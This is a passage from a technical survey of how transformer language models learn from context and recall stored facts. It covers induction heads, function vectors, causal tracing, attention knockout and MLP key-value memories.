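This timing does not establish a cause. Other heads that combine information across layers might form in the same window, and larger models have more room for them. The gain also stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, but different mechanisms could produce the same score. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts, so the score does not reflect this difference.

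### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. Their "smeared key" models use the change mentioned in the previous section, in which each head $h$ blends neighbouring keys:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, induction no longer requires an earlier head. One-layer models with the change showed the sharp rise in the gain, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the rise in a small model, but it does not rule out that large models also use something else.

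Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across the smaller models and their training snapshots. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads increased the gain. They suggest that these ablations damage ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for which the context can help. A model can therefore score higher on this measure while predicting worse overall.

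No ablations were run on the full-scale models, partly because a larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more computation.

### Fuzzy induction

Literal copying alone could not explain most in-context learning, so the hypothesis also needs looser matching. Olsson and colleagues write this as A\* B\* … A → B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If A and A\* are the same word in two languages, an induction head that matches by meaning can help translate a sentence word by word.

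They found heads like this in their 40-layer model. One is the translation head from the previous section, which attends to the words in an earlier translation that correspond to what should come next. Another handles an artificial classification task, in which each line contains a short phrase and a number for its kind. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. It puts about 65% of its attention on lines of the right kind. This head also meets the strict definition of an induction head, since it scores 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying on repeated random tokens.

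These examples show that one head can do both jobs, but not how often this happens or how much of a model's few-shot ability depends on it. Two further arguments are also indirect. A head that looks for similar earlier cases should become more useful as a text gets longer and offers more cases, and the mechanism known from small models could work on abstract features as well as on tokens. Large and small models also go through very similar phase changes, which suggests that the same thing happens in both. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence as follows:

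| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Function vectors

A different mechanism came from experiments on few-shot tasks. A function vector is a vector, summed from a few heads' outputs, that makes a model perform a task when added to an unrelated prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found the relevant heads with a form of activation patching. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, the steps are:

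1. Average each head's output at the final token over many prompts with correct examples of the task.
2. Run the model on prompts in which the answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Averaging this rise over many tasks gives each head a score. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads. If $\mathcal{A}$ is this set and $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, the function vector is

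$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

They added the vector to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
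| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test includes only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples. The figures therefore measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers.

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers after the one where it is added. An induction head, in contrast, raises the logit of a specific token it has found in the prompt.

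Heads that produce function vectors can still look like induction heads. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but some of them do not show this pattern on other repeated text. Heads that produce function vectors also overlap with symbolic induction heads, which match the roles that tokens play. Which heads are selected also depends partly on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output on a task departs from a predicted average. On one task, only two of the ten heads selected this way were also selected by patching.

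### Which heads carry few-shot performance

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the patching method above. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but the scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads on either score were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

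When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed heads also had high function-vector scores. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference between the effects of these two ablations grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

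By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank in larger models. These results do not contradict Olsson and colleagues' ablations, because the two sets of findings concern different abilities and come mostly from models of different sizes.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much they help on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. The result shows that models can maintain few-shot accuracy without most of their specialised induction heads. It is weaker evidence about how function-vector heads work, or whether some of them use a kind of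 matching that tests on random tokens do not detect.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared, which fits this idea, but the order of events cannot show that induction heads are necessary for function-vector heads to develop.

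### Training a model without copying

Şahin and colleagues developed a training method, Hapax, that ignores the loss at any token an induction head could predict from an earlier pair. In "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny Susie", it ignores the loss at the second "Susie" because "Granny Susie" has already occurred. They used Hapax to train a one-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens, excluding 31.7% of them from the loss, and compared it with a model trained normally on the same text.

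Hapax greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues excluded the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduction in training data did not cause the drop. During training, 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with only one in the Hapax model.

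Hapax could still learn from examples in the prompt. On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% accuracy and Hapax 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples with the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and Hapax rose to 22.1%. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, which suggests it had relied heavily on repeating labels from the prompt.

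Hapax's higher score calls for some caution because its training teaches the model to avoid repeating itself, as well as removing the reward for copying. At every token that counts toward its training loss, the continuation an induction head would copy is wrong. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition helps on a test where the right answer never appears among the examples. There is stronger support for the finding that a large reduction in copying left average performance on the standard prompts almost unchanged.

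A stricter version also excluded tokens that were similar to ones an induction head could predict. It removed 52.5% of the tokens, and average accuracy fell to 10.9% on the standard prompts and 12.8% on prompts whose examples did not include the right answer. Because this version discards so much other training signal, it is hard to know how much of the fall comes from the loss of copying.

Function-vector heads still formed under Hapax and remained important for abstractive tasks. This counts against the idea that these heads need a strong induction stage before they can form. But some prefix matching remained, so a weak form of induction might be enough.

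Most of the abrupt gain that Olsson and colleagues observed during the phase change probably came from better copying. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the Hapax model. When they restricted the measure to tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden rise, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

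### Copying tokens and copying words

The idea of fuzzy induction has held up better, though different heads often do the literal and the looser copying. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names instead of single tokens, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. To find these heads, they repeated sequences that ended in a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then patched each head's output at the position just before the repeated word. A head that copies one token at a time should raise the probability of "w". A head that also raises the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, probably carries information about the whole word.

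In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, concept induction heads overlapped little with token induction heads, which copy single tokens. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of the next word, where models often store information about its meaning. Removing concept induction heads made Llama 2 7B worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it could use either type of head to do so. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

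After 32 of its token induction heads were removed, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When asked to copy a Python loop, Llama 3 8B rewrote it as a more compact expression.

Feucht and colleagues also separated concept induction from function vectors. They took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama 2 then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. In translation, concept induction heads largely determine which meaning to express, and function-vector heads determine the task. However, in both Llama models the strongest concept induction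 head was also the strongest function-vector head, so the division is not absolute.

### Induction that uses context

One-token matches can be ambiguous, as with "San" in a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (2025), Saanum, Demircan and colleagues studied this problem with random tokens. They arranged the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeated these blocks in a shuffled sequence. The token after "c" is "a" in one block and "b" in another, so the model has to use earlier tokens to identify the block. In a harder version, the blocks themselves formed larger repeating patterns.

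Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned to attend to the continuation from the right kind of block. Others, in earlier layers, attended to all continuations about equally. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and severely impaired the largest, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are therefore necessary for this task, though it consists entirely of repeated patterns.

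The later heads get their context from earlier ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 4 in layer 13 attends to the previous token, like the previous-token head in the simple circuit. A simple classifier could determine from this head's output, with more than 90% accuracy, whether the current block was the same as the last. After Saanum and colleagues removed the head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the right context. A likely reason is that the previous token's vector already contains information about the tokens before it, so copying that vector forward gives the induction head more than one token to match.

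### Estimating a pattern or recognising a known one

Small models trained on artificial data show even more clearly that in-context learning can have more than one mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states.

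When trained on many chains, the model developed a statistical induction head, which finds all earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the state A was followed by B twice and C once, so the head predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. This works for chains the model has never seen.

With few chains, the model instead learned to recognise which chain it was reading and then used probabilities stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $e$, averages these vectors over the sequence, and combines the average, $\bar{e}$, with the current state $s_n$ to make a prediction:

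$$\bar{e} = \frac{e(s_0, s_1) + e(s_1, s_2) + \dots + e(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = F(s_n, \bar{e})$$

The second MLP layer computes the function $F$, which gives the next state's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced $\bar{e}$ with the average from another chain, the model used that chain's probabilities instead. Like a function vector, $\bar{e}$ identifies the task, and later layers carry it out.

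The change from recognition to statistical induction came at about 94 chains. Above that number, up to an estimated limit of about 7,000 chains, the model learned induction first but could switch to recognition if training continued. The boundary also depended on which circuit formed faster. Slowing the formation of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains at which the change occurred. These thresholds do not carry over to language models, because natural language does not divide neatly into a fixed set of chains. But the experiment shows that better predictions from context are not enough to determine whether a model is estimating a new pattern or recognising an old one.

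### When copying gives the wrong answer

In some tasks, copying and following rules give different answers. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt defines endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um", then asks for many big "wugs". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

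Yang and colleagues tested 17 models and compared the probabilities of these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia 12B favoured copying while the smaller Qwen3 1.7B favoured the right answer.

This ability can develop long after copying does. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence OLMo-2 7B's answer more than the misleading example did. The model chose among four possible answers with better than chance accuracy only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the right form without options at about 3.6 trillion. Olsson and colleagues studied different models, but the gain from context in those models had levelled off by about 5 billion tokens. A measure that stays flat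 from that point on would not show an improvement like this one.

Copying did not seem to explain the weaker models' failures. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2 360M with a penalty that almost eliminated the attention of ten copy-favouring heads to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the right form. Training on artificial documents with definitions of endings followed by prompts for them enabled SmolLM2 models to produce it.

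## How a stored fact reaches the output

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to recall a fact from its weights. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). Experiments on GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia models support a common outline of how the answer reaches the output:

1. In the first layers, attention heads copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the last token of the subject.
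2. MLP layers at that position add many attributes of Michael Jordan to the residual stream, such as his sport, league and team. This stage is subject enrichment.
3. Attention heads bring information about the relation to the final position, at "of".
4. Later heads attend from the final position to "Jordan" and move the requested attribute. This stage is attribute extraction.

The attributes that the model adds to the subject in step 2 cannot depend on the relation, because "plays the sport of" comes after "Jordan" and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

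Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised picture of how one MLP layer could do this. Its first matrix detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, the activation function suppresses weak matches, and the second matrix adds the attributes associated with the full name. A single neuron could detect the name by computing

$$\max(0,\ \text{michael} + \text{jordan} - 1)$$

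where each term is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Real models do something less tidy.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It is a form of activation patching that corrupts the original prompt with random noise instead of using a different prompt. They applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", they added Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring the clean vector at one position and layer.

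If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in each run, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed. This effect in the middle of the network, several words before the answer, was the new finding. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

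Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately to find out which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points and the attention outputs 1.6. At the final token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

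Meng and colleagues also combined the two interventions, restoring a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. In the lowest layers, the clean vector identifies the subject, but the MLP layers still have to turn this into useful information, which they have already done by the higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce a similar change.

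Individual facts differ from these averages. When Meng and colleagues chose the best ten-layer window of MLP outputs for each prompt separately, the average probability of the right answer rose to 23.6%, close to its original level. The decisive token also varied. It was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, although neither is the last token of the name. The method also needs strong noise. When the noise had a third of the standard deviation, the model's performance fell too little for the restored vectors to make a measurable difference.

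Causal tracing shows which activations carry enough information about the subject to restore the answer. Meng and colleagues edited facts by changing MLP weights at the site they found this way, and the next section discusses how much those edits reveal about storage.

### From the subject to the final position

Information at "Jordan" is useful only if it reaches the final position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another in chosen layers. They set the attention score between the two positions to $-\infty$, which makes the attention weight zero after the softmax. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (2021), each on about 1,200 facts that the model completed correctly.

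When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation tends to reach the final position before information about the subject. They blocked several layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J) because information could otherwise move just before or after the blocked layer. Some information may still have reached the final position or an intermediate token in layers below the blocked ones.

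"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examines what the subject's vector contains. It multiplies the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its final-layer vector, and takes the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This rate rises to nearly 50% in the upper layers. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it is 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these associations come from later computation.

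Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token reduced the attributes rate by about 88% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. This supports subject enrichment more directly than causal tracing does, because it measures the content of the vector as well as its effect on the answer. The measure is approximate because the unembedding matrix fits vectors from the last layers best, and because a word that appears in an article about a subject may not express a fact about it.

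The right attribute usually doesn't rank first in the subject's own vector. Geva and colleagues passed each layer's attention output at the final position through the unembedding matrix and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. It did in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL. In those cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000, so the heads did much more than pass on the strongest attribute. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other positions reduced it to 31.5%. MLP outputs ranked the answer first for 31.3% of the facts.

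The attention heads also store some associations themselves, in addition to moving facts stored in MLP layers. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's OV table had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens.

### Adding partial evidence

In the outline above, the relation determines which attribute the later heads extract. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that many heads are less selective than this. In Pythia 2.8B, one head that extracts "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" still does so when the prompt is about his country. The model gets the right answer by adding several contributions, none of which has to be sufficient alone.

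They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, and measured how much each component added directly to the logits at the final position. Since a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they could also split each head's contribution by source. In the notation used earlier, position $j$ contributes

$$W_U\,A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

to the logits at the final position $i$, leaving out layer normalisation. This distinguishes four contributions:

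- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers at the final position promote many answers that fit the relation.

A head counts as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

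The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the sum can give the right answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" even when each part alone gives a wrong one. The columns show what each group adds to the logits of four tokens.

| | Paris | France | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | **2.0** |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | **2.2** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
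| MLP layers | 1.5 | 0.2 | **1.8** | 1.6 |
| Sum | **7.0** | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Paris does not rank first in any row above the sum, but it has the highest total because it is the only token that gets strong support from every group. France fits the subject but is not a city, while Rome and London are cities unrelated to the tower. The softmax widens Paris's lead, giving it a probability of about 78% among these four tokens.

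The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a real mixed head. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 added 1.08 to the logit of "games" and 1.03 to that of "basketball" when reading from the relation. Reading from the subject added 0.40 to "basketball", which put it ahead. The model's full output also reflects both kinds of evidence. For a prompt asking which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the three tokens with the highest logits were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris".

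Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude some components that lowered the logit. Ablation gives less even results. To avoid self-repair, Chughtai and colleagues removed only each group's direct contribution to the logits. The table shows how much the loss increased for three of the relations.

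| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every group contributes, but not in the same way for every fact. The prompts cover a narrow range of facts, mostly about common categories such as sports and countries.

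The additive account suggests that some of the selection Geva and colleagues observed in attribute extraction may come from adding the outputs of several less selective heads, since they measured whole attention layers. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depends on the relation, including one that attends more when the prompt asks for a country or city. These heads select through the query, as Geva and colleagues proposed.

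Larger models may combine the two kinds of evidence earlier. In Pythia 6.9B, one relation head favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues prevented the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head stopped favouring the right sport. Other heads had evidently already copied information about the athlete to those tokens.

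### Decoding individual neurons

These experiments treat each MLP layer as a unit. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Neel Nanda, tried to explain how the neurons inside these layers look up a fact. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%.

In the team's simplified circuit, attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name at its last token. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Five MLP layers then look up the sport, and attention in these layers matters little. The words before the name also make little difference, which suggests that the model looks up the sport whenever it processes the name. Much later, head 20 in layer 16 reads the result.

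The last step was simple enough to replace with a linear classifier, which the team built by combining this head's OV circuit with the unembedding vectors for the three sports. Applied to the residual stream entering layer 16, the classifier identified the sport with 98% accuracy, and it was already about 90% accurate by layer 6. When the team also used the simplified lookup and stopped the circuit at layer 6, accuracy was 85%. A later section covers how well linear maps like this work for other relations.

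The team could therefore say where the lookup happens and read its result, but not explain how the weights carry it out. One difficulty is that a linear detector cannot learn names independently. If $f$ is linear and the input is the sum of two name vectors, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A detector that responds strongly to both basketball players must also respond to at least one of the other two combinations, so the MLP layers have to separate the players from those combinations.

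The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each detect certain full names, as in Beckmann's picture, and directly write everything the model has stored about those people. Google DeepMind's tests contradicted it in three ways:

- Blocking the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so the layers do not simply work in parallel.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
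- The neurons that directly affected the output did only part of the work of combining the names. The team measured how much more a neuron responded to a full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. The neuron's own activation function typically accounted for only about 23% of this extra response, so earlier layers had already done much of the work.

A second hypothesis was that early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code unlike any other name's, and later layers look up that code. The sport should then be impossible to decode in the early layers and suddenly become decodable in the later ones. Instead, a classifier's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLP outputs did go about 60–70% of the way towards breaking the linear pattern in the equation above, so a looser version of the hypothesis may still be right, but the team found that version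 very difficult to test.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active on baseball players than on other athletes. When one baseball player and one other athlete were chosen at random, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia, and it was only one part of a computation spread over many neurons.

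Memorised facts may not allow a much simpler explanation. Knowing Michael Jordan's sport barely helps to predict Tim Duncan's, so the layers have to store something separate for each athlete, and nothing in training favours arranging these entries in a way that people can read. Researchers could still study how later components use the retrieved fact.

### Recognising a name

Detecting whether it has any facts to recall about a person also helps a model answer questions about them. The Google DeepMind team found some evidence of this detection in Pythia. Its early MLP layers produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes than for unfamiliar combinations of the same names.

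In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, has a circuit that is active by default and leads the model to decline to answer. Features that respond to known entities inhibit this circuit, so the model can answer a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person.

The familiarity signal can be wrong. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which the model at first declined to answer a question about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, but began to invent an answer when the researchers added signals of familiarity. Suppressing the circuit for declining had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that such misfires cause many hallucinations. For example, a familiar name could turn off the refusal even if the model has not stored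 the requested fact. The intervention shows that the signal can cause an invented answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

This signal is separate from the recalled attribute, so turning off the refusal does not supply a missing fact. The components that promote plausible answers to the relation can still produce a sport or a city. The additive account therefore helps explain why an invented answer is usually of the right kind.

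### Other models and stages of training

The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers to factual recall differ between model families. Meng and colleagues noticed that attention in the first layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a stronger difference in models based on Qwen, where early attention at the subject's last token contributes more to recall than the MLP layers do. The subject's last token remains important in these models, but the claim that MLP layers do most of the enrichment does not hold for every model family.

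Recall circuits also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens into training, with the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion. For 160 facts, they traced backwards from each output and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified each attention head by whether it was active across the whole sentence, mainly at the subject and answer, or only for answers about a particular relation or fact.

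The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early on, 94 of the 113 had general roles. By the end, 233 heads had general roles, 78 were specific to the answers for a relation and 99 to the answers for individual facts. The fact-specific heads changed the most, keeping their roles from one snapshot to the next only 48% of the time, compared with 95% for general heads. Some of this turnover may come from heads whose contribution is close to the threshold, but the turnover suggests that a model can keep giving the right answer while the heads that help produce it change.

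The MLP layers seemed more stable, but the comparison is uneven. There are only 32 of them, each with thousands of neurons, and Hakimi and colleagues used a much higher threshold for them. Individual neurons could have changed roles without changing how the layer was classified.

OLMo-7B also learned some kinds of fact sooner than others. It took 104 billion tokens to reach 80% accuracy on a group of relations mostly about places, but 293 billion to do so on relations whose answers are people's names, such as the director of a film. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right person harder to single out.

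Researchers can use diffusion language models to test whether the order of the steps depends on the direction of attention. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and every position can attend both backwards and forwards. The subject's position can therefore use the relation even when the relation comes later. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to LLaDA-8B by replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. They scaled the effects from 0 (no recovery of the answer's probability) to 1 (full recovery).

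| Restored components | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.238 |
| The next eight MLP layers | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

Guo and colleagues tested what the first attention layer contributes by restricting what the subject's tokens could attend to. The layer kept 84% of its effect when these tokens could attend only to the relation, but 21% when they could attend only to each other. The MLP layers therefore look up the fact using a vector that already combines the subject with the wording of the relation. They found the same pattern in Dream-7B, and when the attribute was visible and the model had to fill in the subject.

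Early MLP layers thus still do much of the recall in these models, but the relation is available before the lookup instead of after it. This supports the idea that standard language models add many attributes to the subject's representation partly because information about which one is needed is not yet available.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about wide tracing windows. Restoring ten layers at a time produced a second peak in the later layers of LLaDA-8B, which looked like another place where the model retrieves the fact. But when Guo and colleagues tested the layers one at a time, each had only a very small effect, so they concluded that the peak was a sum of many redundant contributions. Meng and colleagues also used ten-layer windows for their MLP results, so those results are better evidence for the region where recall takes place than for any particular layer within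 it.

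## How weights hold a fact and whether it has a location

Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact while a model processes a prompt. Activations last for only one forward pass, so the weights must hold the fact between prompts. The Eiffel Tower's city might be stored in one layer, where someone could find and change it. It might instead be spread over many layers or stored in the vector for the tower's name.

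### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the idea that each neuron in an MLP layer is a small memory. Without the bias terms, the layer's output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is the row of $W_1$ that feeds neuron $i$, and the value $v_i$ is the column of $W_2$ that the neuron writes. (Attention heads have their own, unrelated keys and values.)

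"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and found the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in these passages. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

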